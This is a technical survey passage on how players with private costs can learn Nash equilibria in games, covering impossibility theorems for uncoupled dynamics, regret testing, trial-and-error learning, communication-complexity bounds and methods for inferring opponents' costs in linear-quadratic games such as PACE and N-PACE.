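Players who know only their own costs cannot solve the coupled Riccati equations, so they have to reach an equilibrium by adjusting to one another's play. Most of the general results on how far this can succeed concern Markov games with a single state. A learning rule that fails in some of these games cannot succeed in every Markov game, but it may still work in LQ games, which are a much narrower class.

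### The 2003 impossibility theorem

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, study rules that run in continuous time. If x stands for all the players' current strategies, player i changes its own strategy at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ),

where uᵢ is player i's payoff function. The rule is uncoupled because no other player's payoff function appears in Fᵢ. Player i may still know a great deal, including its entire payoff function and everyone's current strategy. But the rule is deterministic and smooth, and it has no memory beyond the current strategies.

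The theorem concerns families of games in which every game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, which should be the easiest case for a learner. A rule converges on a family if, in every one of its games, the strategies themselves approach the equilibrium from any starting point. Hart and Mas-Colell also require the equilibrium to be linearly stable, meaning that all eigenvalues of the derivative of F there have negative real parts. They exhibit particular games and prove that no uncoupled rule of this kind converges on any family that contains one of them and all games with nearly the same payoffs, however small the allowed difference in payoffs.

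Without the uncoupledness condition the problem is trivial. A rule that knows everyone's payoffs can compute the equilibrium and move straight towards it.

The proof uses the fact that a player's rule prescribes the same move at the same strategies in two games that differ only in the other players' payoffs. Suppose each strategy is a number near zero and each player wants to match twice the other's number, so that player i's payoff is −(xᵢ − 2xⱼ)². The equilibrium is (0, 0). If player 2 is at 0.1, player 1's best response is 0.2. In a second game, player 1 has the same payoffs, but player 2 wants to be at 0.1 whatever player 1 does. The equilibrium of that game is (0.2, 0.1), and a convergent rule must keep player 1 still there. Player 1's payoff function is the same in both games, so player 1 must also stay still at (0.2, 0.1) in the first. If player 1 starts slightly away from 0.2 while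 player 2 stays at 0.1, player 1 must move back.

The same reasoning works for every value of the opponent's strategy near zero. In the first game the players must therefore move approximately according to

dx₁/dt = −a(x₁ − 2x₂) and dx₂/dt = −b(x₂ − 2x₁),

with a and b positive. If both are at 0.1, each moves towards 0.2, and the pair moves away from the equilibrium. No choice of a and b prevents this.

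This version has a gap. If strategies are numbers in a bounded interval, the best responses have to bend back to stay inside it, and the bend creates other equilibria where the players could settle. Hart and Mas-Colell avoid these extra equilibria by making each strategy a point in a disc and rotating the players' targets away from the centre, which leaves (0, 0) as the only equilibrium while preserving the instability.

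Their other example has three players with two actions each. Each player wants to choose a different action from the next player in the circle, and at the only equilibrium everyone randomises evenly. When player 2 randomises evenly, player 1 is indifferent between its actions. Small changes to player 3's payoffs can make any probability near one half player 1's equilibrium strategy. Player 1's rule doesn't use player 3's payoffs, so it must keep player 1's strategy still at all of these probabilities. The derivative of player 1's motion with respect to its own strategy is therefore zero, and the same is true for the other two players. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian add up to the sum of these derivatives, so they cannot all have negative real parts.

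The calculation with a and b also applies to the running example. Near the equilibrium where both players use a gain of 0.699, a player's best response falls by about 1.15 for each unit increase in the opponent's gain. Two players who each move smoothly towards their best response will drift away from that equilibrium, because 1.15 × 1.15 is greater than 1. At the other two equilibria, where one player's gain is 1.309 and the other's is 0.191, the slopes are about 1.21 and 0.46. Their product is 0.56, which is less than 1, so the players return after a small disturbance. The players can therefore still converge to one of these two equilibria.

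Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules do converge in special families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games, where a player's own payoffs determine the opponent's. Their theorem does not cover rules that use more of the past, or rules that are close to equilibrium most of the time without settling there. They also note that uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria, a weaker notion that allows the players' actions to depend on common signals. LQ games can be another special family where uncoupled rules converge, since Chu and colleagues prove convergence for radically uncoupled players under a stability condition.

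*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2023) does not assume uncoupledness. It covers any continuous deterministic rule that maps the players' current mixed strategies to the next ones, even a rule built with knowledge of every payoff. In some games, no such rule converges to the Nash equilibria from all starting points. Those games must have more than one equilibrium, because a rule can always move straight towards a unique one. They are also degenerate, meaning that a small change in the payoffs breaks the construction. For approximate equilibria with a small enough tolerance, however, the paper finds a set of games of positive measure in which every such rule fails.

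### Random search with memory

Rules that use randomness and memory can achieve more, and a small payoff table helps show how. One play is a complete run of the running example from x = 1, and each player chooses a gain of 0.6 or 1 for the whole run. The cost formula gives the following table, with player 1's cost first.

| | Player 2 uses 0.6 | Player 2 uses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 uses 0.6 | 1.69, 1.69 | 0.73, 1.49 |
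| Player 1 uses 1 | 1.49, 0.73 | 1.25, 1.25 |

Each player prefers a gain of 1 if the other uses 0.6, and a gain of 0.6 if the other uses 1. The table therefore has two pure equilibria, in which one player uses the high gain and the other the low one. It also has a mixed equilibrium in which each uses the high gain with probability 0.28.

*Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) proposes a rule for games of this kind that depends only on the last two plays. A player repeats its action if no player's action changed between those plays and its own action was a best response. Otherwise it picks an action at random. Each player has to see the others' actions but needs to know only its own payoffs. In every finite game that has a pure equilibrium, play eventually settles at such an equilibrium with probability one. In the table above, the players choose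 at random until they happen to play the same equilibrium twice in a row, which takes ten plays on average.

Two periods of memory are necessary in general. If players remember only the last play, the argument from the 2003 theorem applies again, and a player who is best-responding must repeat its action. Hart and Mas-Colell construct a game with three actions per player and a single pure equilibrium, at which both players use the third action. At every other pair of actions, at least one player is best-responding. If neither player is using the third action, at most one of them can switch to it. The other player is then best-responding and does not move, so play never reaches the equilibrium. With two periods of memory, players can test for equilibrium when a play repeats and search freely otherwise.

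Mixed equilibria are harder to reach. Hart and Mas-Colell show that no uncoupled rule that depends only on a fixed number of recent plays, and applies the same formula at every date, can make the players' probabilities converge almost surely to approximate equilibria in every game. Suppose player 1 has the same payoffs in two games, but its equilibrium probability for some action is low in one and high in the other. If chance produces a long run of that action, player 1 sees the same recent plays in both games and must respond in the same way, so its response cannot be near equilibrium in both. A player that can store a fixed amount of information of its own choosing avoids this problem. Once a test of some probabilities succeeds, the player records them and stops searching.

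### Regret testing with payoffs only

These rules still require players to see each other's actions. *Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006) showed that two players can come close to equilibrium even when each sees only its own payoffs and may not know it has an opponent.

Each player uses a mixed strategy for a large number of plays, but occasionally picks an action uniformly at random instead. At the end of this period, it compares its average payoff from the mixed strategy with the average payoff of each action in the random plays. If some action did better than the mixed strategy by more than a fixed tolerance, the player picks a new mixed strategy at random, and every mixed strategy must have some chance of being picked. Otherwise it keeps its current strategy for another period.

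In the payoff table above, suppose each hat holds ten tickets, so that there are 11 possible hats, and a day has 10,000 plays. A call comes with probability 0.1, and the tolerance is 0.05. Both players start with hats full of 0.6 tickets. Because of the phone calls, each player actually uses the gain of 1 in 5 per cent of plays. Player 1's average cost off the phone is therefore

0.95 × 1.694 + 0.05 × 0.726 = 1.646.

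In the 500 or so plays in which it was on the phone and chose a gain of 1, its average cost is

0.95 × 1.488 + 0.05 × 1.25 = 1.476.

The difference of 0.17 exceeds the tolerance, so player 1 picks a new hat. Player 2 is in the same position and does the same.

Suppose player 1 now draws a hat full of 1s and player 2 again draws one full of 0.6s. At the end of the next day, player 1 finds that its cost would have been 0.17 higher with the low gain, and player 2 finds that its cost would have been 0.49 higher with the high gain, so both keep their hats. Player 1 would abandon its hat only if its estimate were wrong by 0.22, and the typical sampling error is about 0.01. The players will therefore keep these hats for a very long time, although neither knows that they are at an equilibrium.

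The players can also stop elsewhere. Of the 121 possible pairs of hats, 31 keep both players' expected regret within the tolerance, and 15 of these surround the mixed equilibrium. When both players pick new hats, they have about a one in four chance of picking one of the 31. Some of these pairs are only just within the tolerance, so sampling error will make the players leave them sooner.

By Foster and Young's theorem, for any ε above 0 the parameters can be chosen so that, at every sufficiently late time, the players' behaviour is an ε-equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε. Play does not converge, because an unlucky day of samples will eventually make a player discard a good hat and restart the search, which may end at a different equilibrium. In the example, the two players could then exchange the burden of control. Even while they hold their hats, the phone calls keep them slightly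 off equilibrium. When player 2 holds a hat of 0.6s against player 1's hat of 1s, its calls lower its payoff by about 0.024 per play.

The proof shows that the players spend nearly all their time near equilibrium if the days are long enough. This is because the chance of finding an equilibrium when both players choose new hats has a fixed lower limit, while the chance of leaving one by mistake falls exponentially with the length of the day.

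The proof requires very long days. The costs in the table differ by less than 1, so subtracting each from 1.7 gives a payoff between 0 and 1, as the theorem assumes. For ε = 0.1, Foster and Young's bounds then require a tolerance of about 0.0002, hats with more than 54,000 tickets and days of about 7 × 10¹⁷ plays. A computer that ran a billion plays a second would need 21 years to finish one such day. These bounds are sufficient but probably far from necessary. In the example, a day of 10,000 plays already separates good hats from bad, but the theorem's guarantee does not cover days that short.

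The right tolerance also depends on the game. The proof needs it to be small compared with the worst regret a player can avoid by choosing its strategy well, which is 0.148 in the table. A player who does not know the game cannot calculate this number, so Foster and Young slowly tighten all the parameters during play. In any two-player game, the players' behaviour then converges in probability to the set of Nash equilibria.

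In *Global Nash convergence of Foster and Young's regret testing*, Germano and Lugosi extend the method to almost all games with any finite number of players and strengthen the convergence to almost sure. In their version, every player uses the same parameters and changes strategy at the same moments, which requires some prior coordination. They also estimate that the time needed grows at least exponentially with the number of players and the number of actions.

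Random search has a further problem in an LQ game because some combinations of gains are unstable. If both players in the running example drew their gains uniformly between 0 and 2, a quarter of the draws would make the closed loop unstable, and both costs would be infinite. Foster and Young's theorem assumes bounded payoffs, so it does not apply to such a search. A player would first have to restrict itself to gains that keep the loop stable whatever its opponent does, but the only gain that does so against every opponent gain strictly between 0 and 2 is exactly 1.

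### Trial and error

*Learning by Trial and Error* (Young, 2008) removes the statistics from the procedure. Each player remembers a benchmark action and a benchmark payoff, and is in one of four moods. A content player repeats its benchmark action but occasionally tries another, which it adopts only if its payoff rises. If its payoff changes when it did not experiment, another player must have changed actions. The player then becomes hopeful if its payoff rose or watchful if it fell, and waits one more play to see whether the change lasts. If a rise lasts, the player takes the higher payoff as its new benchmark. If a fall lasts, it becomes discontent and tries actions at random until, at a random time, it becomes content with its current action.

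Suppose both players in the payoff table use a gain of 0.6 and are content with a cost of 1.69. Player 1 tries a gain of 1, which lowers its cost to 1.49, and adopts it. Player 2 has not changed its gain, but its cost drops to 0.73, so it becomes hopeful. Its cost is 0.73 again on the next play, so it becomes content with 0.73 as its new benchmark. The players are now at an equilibrium. If player 1 later tries 0.6 again, its cost rises to 1.69 and it goes back to 1. Player 2's cost also rises for that one play, so it becomes watchful, and it is content again once player 1 goes back.

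A single experiment can thus take the players into an equilibrium, but leaving one for good takes two experiments close together. If players experiment with probability ε, the probability of leaving an equilibrium is of order ε² or less. Young proves that the share of time players spend at pure equilibria is therefore as close to 1 as desired when experiments are rare enough. This result requires that the game have a pure equilibrium and that every group of players be able to affect the payoff of someone outside it. Almost all games with a pure equilibrium meet the second condition.

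Young's result guarantees equilibrium play only for a share of the time because players who see their own payoffs but not the others' actions cannot work out what their alternatives would earn. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) noted that such players would apparently have to keep experimenting even at an equilibrium, and each experiment is a departure from it. Babichenko (2012), in *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria*, proved that no rule using only a player's own actions and payoffs makes play converge almost surely to pure equilibria in almost all games that have them. The two-period rule does this when players see one another's actions, so that information matters. Babichenko also constructed a payoff-only rule that converges almost surely to an ε-equilibrium, which allows occasional experiments.

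### How long the search must take

All of these rules search more or less exhaustively, so the time they need grows quickly with the size of the game. With ten players, two actions each and a single pure equilibrium, the two-period rule has to find the equilibrium among 1,024 action combinations twice in a row, which takes roughly a million plays. Results from communication complexity, the study of how many bits people must exchange to compute something from information they hold separately, show that no uncoupled rule is much faster in the worst case.

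Suppose Alice holds player 1's payoff table and Bob holds player 2's, each with N actions. They can simulate any uncoupled learning rule by telling each other their player's action in each round. Alice can work out player 1's next action because the rule uses only player 1's payoffs and the history of play, and Bob can do the same for player 2. Each round takes about 2 log₂ N bits of communication, so if finding an equilibrium requires at least B bits, learning one takes at least B/(2 log₂ N) rounds. This bound holds even if each player knows its whole payoff function and sees every action, so it also applies to players who see only the payoffs of the actions they played.

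*The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures* (Hart and Mansour, 2007) applies this connection to games with n players and two actions each. It starts from the known result that if Alice and Bob each hold a subset of a set S, any fixed protocol that always finds out whether the subsets overlap needs |S| bits in the worst case. The proof lets S be the set of all 2ⁿ combinations of actions and splits the players into two teams, each with its own subset. A team's members get a high payoff when the combination lies in their team's subset. Otherwise, two of them play matching pennies, a game in which one player always wants to change its action. A combination is therefore a pure equilibrium exactly when it lies in both subsets. Finding a pure equilibrium, or establishing that there is none, settles whether the subsets overlap, so it takes at least 2ⁿ bits in the worst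 case. The players' actions transmit n bits per round, so this requires at least 2ⁿ/n rounds, or about 36 million for 30 players.

Hart and Mansour show that correlated equilibria of the same games require only polynomially many bits, so the size of the payoff tables, which also grows exponentially with n, does not by itself explain the result.

Earlier work left open whether approximate Nash equilibria are easier to reach. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2016) proved that for some constant ε they are not. With n players and two actions each, any uncoupled rule needs a number of rounds exponential in n to reach an ε-equilibrium, even if a small fraction of the players are exempt from the equilibrium condition. For two players with N actions each, the number of rounds grows at least as a power of N. The proofs cover randomised rules and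 need no unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP. Only finding an equilibrium is hard, because the players can check whether a given pair of strategies is one with a constant amount of communication.

According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), Göös and Rubinstein have since raised the two-player bound to nearly N². Each payoff table has N² entries, so in the worst case the players can do little better than reveal a whole table. The bound holds only when the tolerance ε is small. Babichenko and Rubinstein cite a protocol that, when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, finds an ε-equilibrium with ε of about 0.38 using a number of bits polynomial in log N.

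The hard games have payoff tables with no simple pattern. In an LQ game, each player's cost function consists of a few matrices, which in the running example reduce to the two weights 0.25 and 1. If the dynamics are common knowledge, Alice could send Bob those two numbers and Bob could compute the equilibria, so these lower bounds do not rule out fast learning in LQ games. Players could even transmit their weights through their actions, using an agreed code in the first few periods. As Hart and Mas-Colell remarked in 2006, such a rule would technically be uncoupled but would defeat the purpose of uncoupledness. A player's ordinary behaviour also carries information about its weights, which an observer may be able to extract without any code.

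### Players with beliefs about each other's strategies

Unlike players following the earlier rules, a Bayesian player models its opponents. It starts with a probability distribution over their strategies, where a strategy specifies what to do after every possible history of the repeated game. The player updates this belief by Bayes' rule and always plays a best response to it. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that such players converge to Nash equilibrium with probability one if, as Foster and Young summarise the condition, every event that can happen under the players' actual strategies had positive probability under their beliefs. The players do not need to know each other's payoffs or share a common prior.

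The result is an equilibrium of the repeated game, but the players need not repeat a single equilibrium of the payoff table. For example, alternating between the two pure equilibria in the table above, with each player using the high gain every other time, is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. Each player's average cost is then 1.11.

John Nachbar objected that the condition on beliefs is very hard to meet. In the running example, suppose each player believes that the other uses a constant gain but is unsure which one. Player 1 watches for a while, updates its belief and changes its own gain. Player 2 had assigned this change probability zero, so it cannot use Bayes' rule to update on it.

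Player 2 could widen its beliefs to include opponents who adjust to the last ten periods of play. But player 2 has to use the whole history of play to find out which of these opponents it faces, so its own strategy is not a ten-period strategy. If player 1 holds the same beliefs about player 2, player 1 is now wrong in the same way as before. Widening the beliefs again tends to make the best response even more complicated. Player 1 could avoid this if it could predict player 2's best response, but that response depends on player 2's costs. Foster and Young list Nachbar's papers of 1997 and 2005 among several that find the condition difficult to satisfy when players do not know one another's payoff functions.

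## Estimating the other players' costs from their behaviour

One way around Nachbar's objection is to estimate the opponent's costs from its behaviour, then solve the game with the methods for known costs. Researchers call the first step an inverse game. In an LQ game, the inputs are the dynamics and either the players' gains or recorded states and actions from which to calculate the gains. The output is a set of weights Qᵢ and Rᵢ for which those gains are a feedback Nash equilibrium. Rudolf Kalman studied the one-player version in 1964.

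Against an opponent with a fixed policy, a player needs to know only the opponent's gain, and a later section covers methods that estimate only that gain. Knowing player 2's costs helps player 1 predict how player 2 will react to a change in player 1's policy. Suppose the gains are 1.309 and 0.191, and player 1 considers lowering its gain to 1. If player 1 knows that player 2's weight on the state is 0.25, it can calculate that player 2 would raise its gain to 0.39. It couldn't calculate this from player 2's current gain alone.

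### What the observed gains determine

The best-response condition, solved for player 2's weight on the state divided by its weight on effort, is

σ₂ = k₂(1 − c²)/c − k₂².

At the gains 1.309 and 0.191, the closed loop is 0.5, so σ₂ = 0.286 − 0.036 = 0.25, the true value. The formula also gives 0.25 at the other two equilibria. In this game, the inverse problem of finding costs from gains has one solution, even though the forward problem of finding gains from costs has three.

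The formula gives only a ratio because multiplying all of a player's weights by the same positive number does not change its behaviour. A player that minimises 0.25x² + u² acts the same as one that minimises x² + 4u². Estimators therefore have to fix the scale by convention, for example by setting the weight on effort to 1. They also have to exclude a cost that is always zero, which is consistent with any behaviour because it makes the player indifferent between all policies.

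With several state variables, quite different costs can produce the same gains. Ren and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games*, count the unknowns when costs may change over time and include a linear term. In a game with three state variables, a player with one input has 13 unknown weights at each step, but its policy gives only four equations.

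Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Suppose the state consists of a position p and a velocity v, with p(t+1) = p(t) + v(t), and the players can directly control only the velocity. One player's cost at each step is p² + v² + u², and another's is p² − pv + 0.5v² + u². The second cost differs from the first by 0.5(p(t)² − p(t+1)²). Over the whole game these differences add up to 0.5p(0)², which no player can affect. The two players therefore behave identically against any opponents.

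Other ambiguity in the costs does matter. Take two state variables, x₁ and x₂, where player 1 can push only x₁ and player 2 only x₂. If player 1 reacts only to x₁, player 2 cannot influence x₁, so player 2's behaviour is the same whether its weight on x₁² is 0 or 100. If player 1 later begins to react to x₂ as well, player 2 can move x₁ indirectly, and its weight on x₁² starts to affect its behaviour. An estimate of player 2's costs that reproduced its old gains perfectly could then predict its new gains badly.

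### From a trajectory to gains to costs

When an observer sees both states and actions, the standard first step is to estimate each player's feedback gain by regressing its actions on the states. At equilibrium in the running example, the state goes 1, 0.5, 0.25 and player 2's actions are −0.191, −0.095, −0.048. The least-squares estimate of player 2's gain is −Σu₂x / Σx² = 0.191. *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear–Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (Günther, Handwerker and colleagues, 2026) uses the matrix version of this estimator, which recovers the gains exactly if the observed states span the state space and the actions are measured without error.

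The second step puts the estimated gains into the coupled Riccati equations. With F for the closed-loop matrix, player i's equations can be written as

RᵢKᵢ = BᵢᵀPᵢF and Pᵢ = Qᵢ + FᵀPᵢF + KᵢᵀRᵢKᵢ.

Once the gains are known, these equations are linear in Qᵢ, Rᵢ and Pᵢ, and player i's equations contain no other player's costs. An observer can therefore estimate each player's costs separately.

For player 2 in the running example, the first equation is 0.191 = 0.5p₂, so p₂ = 0.382. The second equation then gives a state weight of 0.25.

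The last step deals with the fact that different costs can be consistent with the same gains. Ren and Kamgarpour pick one set of weights by least squares, with a constraint that keeps the unknown weights positive. Günther and colleagues describe the whole set of costs consistent with the gains. The second approach is safer if the costs will be used to predict behaviour in new conditions, because the data do not support a prediction that varies across the set.

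Small errors in the gains usually cause small errors in the costs. If the estimate of k₂ is 0.201 instead of 0.191 and the closed loop is known exactly, the estimated weight is 0.261. Ren and Kamgarpour prove for finite-horizon games that if the estimated gains are within ε of the true gains, the error in the cost weights is proportional to ε, provided that the same positivity constraints bind with and without the error. The number of recorded runs needed for accuracy ε grows as 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many runs.

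Their method works backwards from the final step because the equations for each step use the weights already found for the next one, so errors accumulate. If the policy estimate at each step has a 99 per cent chance of being accurate, the guarantee for the first step of a 20-step game holds with a probability of at least 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent.

Ren and Kamgarpour tested the method on a simulated intersection with three cars whose cost weights change as they approach and separate. Using 20 recorded runs with noisy measurements of the cars' inputs, the method recovered costs that reproduced the state trajectories with an average error of 0.47. With 100 runs the error fell to 0.10, close to the 0.07 it reached when given the exact policies.

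Random disturbances to the state do not bias these estimates if their size is constant, because they leave the equilibrium gains of an LQ game unchanged. Günther and colleagues treat disturbances that grow with the state or with the players' actions, as in human movement, where stronger efforts are less precise. Such noise changes the equilibrium by adding a term to each player's gain equation that acts like an extra penalty on effort. If this term were left out of the estimation, a player's caution about noisy actions would tend to be mistaken for a high cost of effort.

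*Inverse Dynamic Games With Process Noise and Unknown Target States* also handles players who steer towards targets the observer does not know. Its linear estimator converges to the true values as data accumulate, even with noisy measurements.

### Fitting costs to incomplete observations

Observers often see less than this. A camera records where cars are but not how hard their drivers press the pedals. *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations* (Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2023) estimates costs from such data by maximum likelihood. The method chooses the costs, states and actions that together make the observations most probable, while requiring the states and actions to satisfy the equilibrium conditions for those costs. With Gaussian measurement noise, this means minimising the squared distance between the observed and predicted measurements.

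The equilibrium conditions fill in the missing data, because the unobserved actions must be ones the players would have chosen. Older methods first estimate the states and actions by smoothing the data without considering the game, then look for costs that fit those estimates.

Peters and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulated game in which two vehicles cross paths on the way to their goals. They ran 880 trials at 22 noise levels. When the full state was observed, the two-stage method estimated costs for which the game could not be solved again in 104 trials. When the vehicles' speeds were hidden, this happened in 218 trials. The joint method never failed in this way, and its estimates were more accurate in both settings.

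The joint method's advantage over the two-stage method was larger when the observer saw only the beginning of the game. In one trial, a vehicle turned left early to avoid a later encounter with another vehicle. The two-stage method considered only the observed steps, so it explained the turn by assigning the vehicle an extremely high cost for being near others. The joint method also accounted for the rest of the game and explained the turn with a modest cost. On average, the joint method predicted the next ten steps better after observing 5 steps than the two-stage method did after 15.

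The joint method is slower, and its optimisation problem is non-convex even in an LQ game, so the result can depend on the starting guess. It also assumes the players are at an open-loop equilibrium. According to Ren and Kamgarpour, others have since applied maximum likelihood to feedback equilibria.

An observer who sees only the state may be unable to separate the players' gains, even with perfect measurements. If someone outside the running example sees the state halve at every step, the gains must add up to 1.5. Every pair of positive gains with that sum is an equilibrium of some game, namely the one in which both players' weights equal k₁k₂. For example, two gains of 0.75 would mean weights of 0.5625, and gains of 1.2 and 0.3 would mean weights of 0.36. This problem does not arise in the traffic simulations, because each vehicle's motion reveals its own driver's actions. It does not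 arise for player 1 either, because player 1 knows its own gain and can subtract it from the sum.

### When the other player is still learning

All of these estimators assume that the players are already at equilibrium. This assumption is reasonable for experienced drivers observed by a researcher, but false for two players who are still learning each other's costs.

Suppose player 2 starts with a gain of 0, and the players take turns best-responding. Player 1 chooses 1.5376, player 2 responds with 0.1065, and player 1 moves to 1.4106. Player 1 now estimates player 2's weight. With a closed loop of 0.4829, the formula gives 0.158, which is 37 per cent too low.

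The formula is wrong because it treats 0.1065 as a best response to player 1's current gain, but player 2 chose it in response to player 1's earlier gain, 1.5376. With the earlier gain in the formula, the closed loop is 0.3559 and the estimate is 0.25.

Player 1 would have trouble noticing the mistake, because the players are at equilibrium in the game it has inferred. Its gain of 1.4106 is a best response to player 2's gain of 0.1065, and a player with the inferred weight of 0.158 would choose 0.1065 in response to 1.4106. Player 1 finds out that something is wrong only when player 2 raises its gain to 0.149.

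If the players continue, player 1's successive estimates are 0.158, 0.208 and 0.229, and they approach 0.25 as the changes in the gains shrink. The errors do no harm here because player 1 responds to player 2's gain and does not use the estimated weight. If both players act on their estimates, an error in one player's estimate changes that player's behaviour, which the other player then misreads.

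An estimator that allows costs to change over time would not solve this problem. It could fit player 2's changing gain perfectly with a weight that rises from 0.158 to 0.229, even though only player 2's policy had changed.

### Modelling the other player's learning

*PACE* (Peer-Aware Cost Estimation; Soltanian and Zhang, 2025) removes the bias by having each player model how the other learns. It applies to two-player LQ games in continuous time. Both players know the dynamics and the weights on effort, and they see the state but not each other's actions. Each player has to learn the other's weights on the state.

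Player 1 keeps two estimates. One is of player 2's weights. The other is of what player 2 currently believes about player 1's weights. At every time step player 1 does the following:

1. It observes the state, acts, and adds the state, its action and its current predictions to a record of the last N steps.
2. For each step in the record, it calculates what player 2 would have done if it had the weights player 1 now attributes to it and had held the beliefs player 1 attributed to it at the time.
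3. It predicts the resulting states, compares them with the observed ones, and adjusts its estimate of player 2's weights by gradient descent to reduce the difference.
4. It simulates player 2 making the same kind of adjustment, and updates its estimate of player 2's beliefs.
5. It solves the coupled Riccati equations with both estimates to predict player 2's next gain, and best-responds to that prediction.

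The usual alternative treats the other player as an expert who already knows everyone's costs. It differs from PACE in step 2, where it has player 1 assume that player 2 responded to player 1's true policy. This assumption gave the incorrect 0.158 in the running example. PACE instead does the equivalent of putting 1.5376 into the formula.

Soltanian and Zhang prove that the estimates converge exponentially to the true weights if the initial guesses give stabilising policies, the learning rate is small enough and the state keeps varying enough to be informative. Under these conditions, the system stays stable throughout, and the policies converge to the Nash equilibrium.

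This is a strong result, but its proof accounts only for the error in player 1's estimate of player 2's weights. The proof assumes that player 1 is right about player 2's beliefs, which amounts to assuming that player 1 knows player 2's initial beliefs and how player 2 learns.

Estimating the costs also requires the state to keep moving. In the running example, the state falls below 0.001 after ten steps of equilibrium play, and measurement noise would soon hide any further information about the players' costs.

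The estimates can reach the true weights only if no other weights produce the same gains. In continuous time, adding a multiple of pv to a player's cost does not change its behaviour, for the same reason as in the position and velocity example. A version of PACE that estimated this term could not recover its true value. Soltanian and Zhang avoid this problem in their experiments by giving each player only one or two unknown weights and no such cross terms.

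Finally, the proof treats the Nash equilibrium as unique. If a game has several, two players can learn each other's weights perfectly and still compute different equilibria. The running example shows how much this can raise their costs.

In the first experiment, a simulated driver and an automated system share control of a car's steering, and each has one unknown weight. The true weights were 1 and 2, and Soltanian and Zhang ran 500 simulations with initial guesses drawn between 0 and 10. With PACE, the estimates came within about 20 per cent of the true values in every run. When each player treated the other as an expert, 85 per cent of the runs failed to converge, and the interaction became unstable.

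The second experiment shows a much smaller difference. A simulated person and a robot move the robot's arm back and forth between two points, changing direction every two seconds, and each has two unknown weights. Both methods converged. The four estimates came within 10 per cent of the true values in 4.3 to 7.1 seconds with PACE and in 6.2 to 9.3 seconds with the expert assumption. For one of the weights the times were almost equal, at 6.7 and 7.1 seconds. Treating a learner as an expert can therefore fail badly or only slow the estimation, depending on the game, the initial errors and the learning rate.

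### The nonlinear version

Soltanian and Zhang's N-PACE (AAMAS 2026) extends the method to nonlinear games. At each step, a player makes an LQ approximation of the game around a predicted trajectory, solves it, and repeats until the trajectory stops changing. Unlike the original method, N-PACE requires each player to see the other's actions.

Soltanian and Zhang also explain why the expert assumption can fail at any learning rate. Let e₁ be the error in player 2's estimate of player 1's cost parameter, and e₂ the error in player 1's estimate of player 2's. In the simplest symmetric case without noise, the errors change at each step according to

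e₁(new) = (1 − αm²)e₁ − αmh·e₂,

and the same with e₁ and e₂ exchanged. Here α is the learning rate, m is how strongly a player's action depends on its own cost parameter, and h is how strongly it depends on the player's estimate of the other's parameter. If h is larger than m in magnitude, the errors can grow for every positive α. With m = 1, h = 1.5 and α = 0.1, errors of equal size and opposite sign grow by 5 per cent per step. Reducing α to 0.01 only slows the growth to 0.5 per cent.

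Under N-PACE the term with h disappears because each player accounts for what the other believes. The errors then shrink whenever α is small enough and the actions keep providing information.

The theorem applies to games in which the unknown parameter enters the cost in a limited way, for example as the position of a player's goal. One such game is a simulated lunar lander in which one player controls the angle and knows only the horizontal target, while the other controls the thrust and knows only the vertical target. The lander came down close to the target with N-PACE but landed elsewhere with the expert assumption.

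The theorem does not cover the driving experiments, where the unknown parameter is the weight on keeping a safe distance. There the evidence comes only from simulation. Soltanian and Zhang ran 300 games at an intersection with randomly drawn levels of aggressiveness:

| Method | Collisions in 300 games | Average crossing time (s) | Average control effort (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players know both costs | 0 | 1.497 | 5.00 |
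| Each treats the other as an expert | 13 | 1.593 | 4.92 |
| N-PACE | 4 | 1.599 | 4.86 |
| Each prepares for the worst possible opponent | 2 | 1.651 | 6.23 |
| N-PACE with signalling | 0 | 1.499 | 5.44 |

A difference as large as 13 against 4 would arise by chance about one time in twenty, so this is moderate evidence for N-PACE over the expert assumption. The best results came from signalling, in which a player adds to its own cost a penalty on the other player's estimation error, and so drives in a way that makes its aggressiveness easier to recognise. With a penalty a tenth as large, there was one collision. Signalling takes more control effort, and the players do not minimise their original costs until the estimates are correct and the penalty vanishes.

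### If the assumed learning rule is wrong

N-PACE players know each other's learning rules and initial estimates. If both also start with the same pair of estimates, their estimates stay identical throughout the game. Soltanian and Zhang describe the learning as effectively centralised, although each player does its own calculations. The players have private costs but have agreed in advance on how to learn about them, which is plausible for a fleet of vehicles from one manufacturer and much less so for competing firms.

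Soltanian and Zhang simulated a lane merge in which each car was wrong about how the other learns. Each car started out believing that the other had an aggressiveness parameter of 100, where lower values mean more aggressive driving. The true values were 5 and 80. In 50 runs, each car's guess about the other's initial belief was wrong by up to 70 per cent. In another 50, its guess about the initial variance of that belief, which determines how fast the other learns, was wrong by up to 55 per cent. N-PACE converged in every run and did better than the expert assumption, but it began to diverge when the errors about the initial belief were larger.

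In these tests the players still assumed the right kind of learning rule. The running example shows how a wrong assumption can distort the estimate. Suppose player 1 lowers its gain from 1.5376 to 1.4106, and player 2 is an expert that immediately best-responds with 0.149. If player 1 believes that player 2 is still responding to the old gain, it estimates player 2's weight as 0.406 instead of the true 0.25. This error is larger than the one player 1 made by mistaking a learner for an expert.

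Misjudging the speed of learning also causes errors. If player 2 moves only halfway from 0 to its best response of 0.1065, but player 1 thinks it has moved all the way, player 1's estimate is 0.106.

Soltanian and Zhang note that the learning rule may be unknown when humans interact with robots, and suggest learning it from data, perhaps with transformers. A player would then need earlier data on how similar opponents learn. It would also have to separate the effects of the opponent's costs, beliefs and learning rule on the opponent's behaviour, and a single short interaction may not contain enough information to do so.

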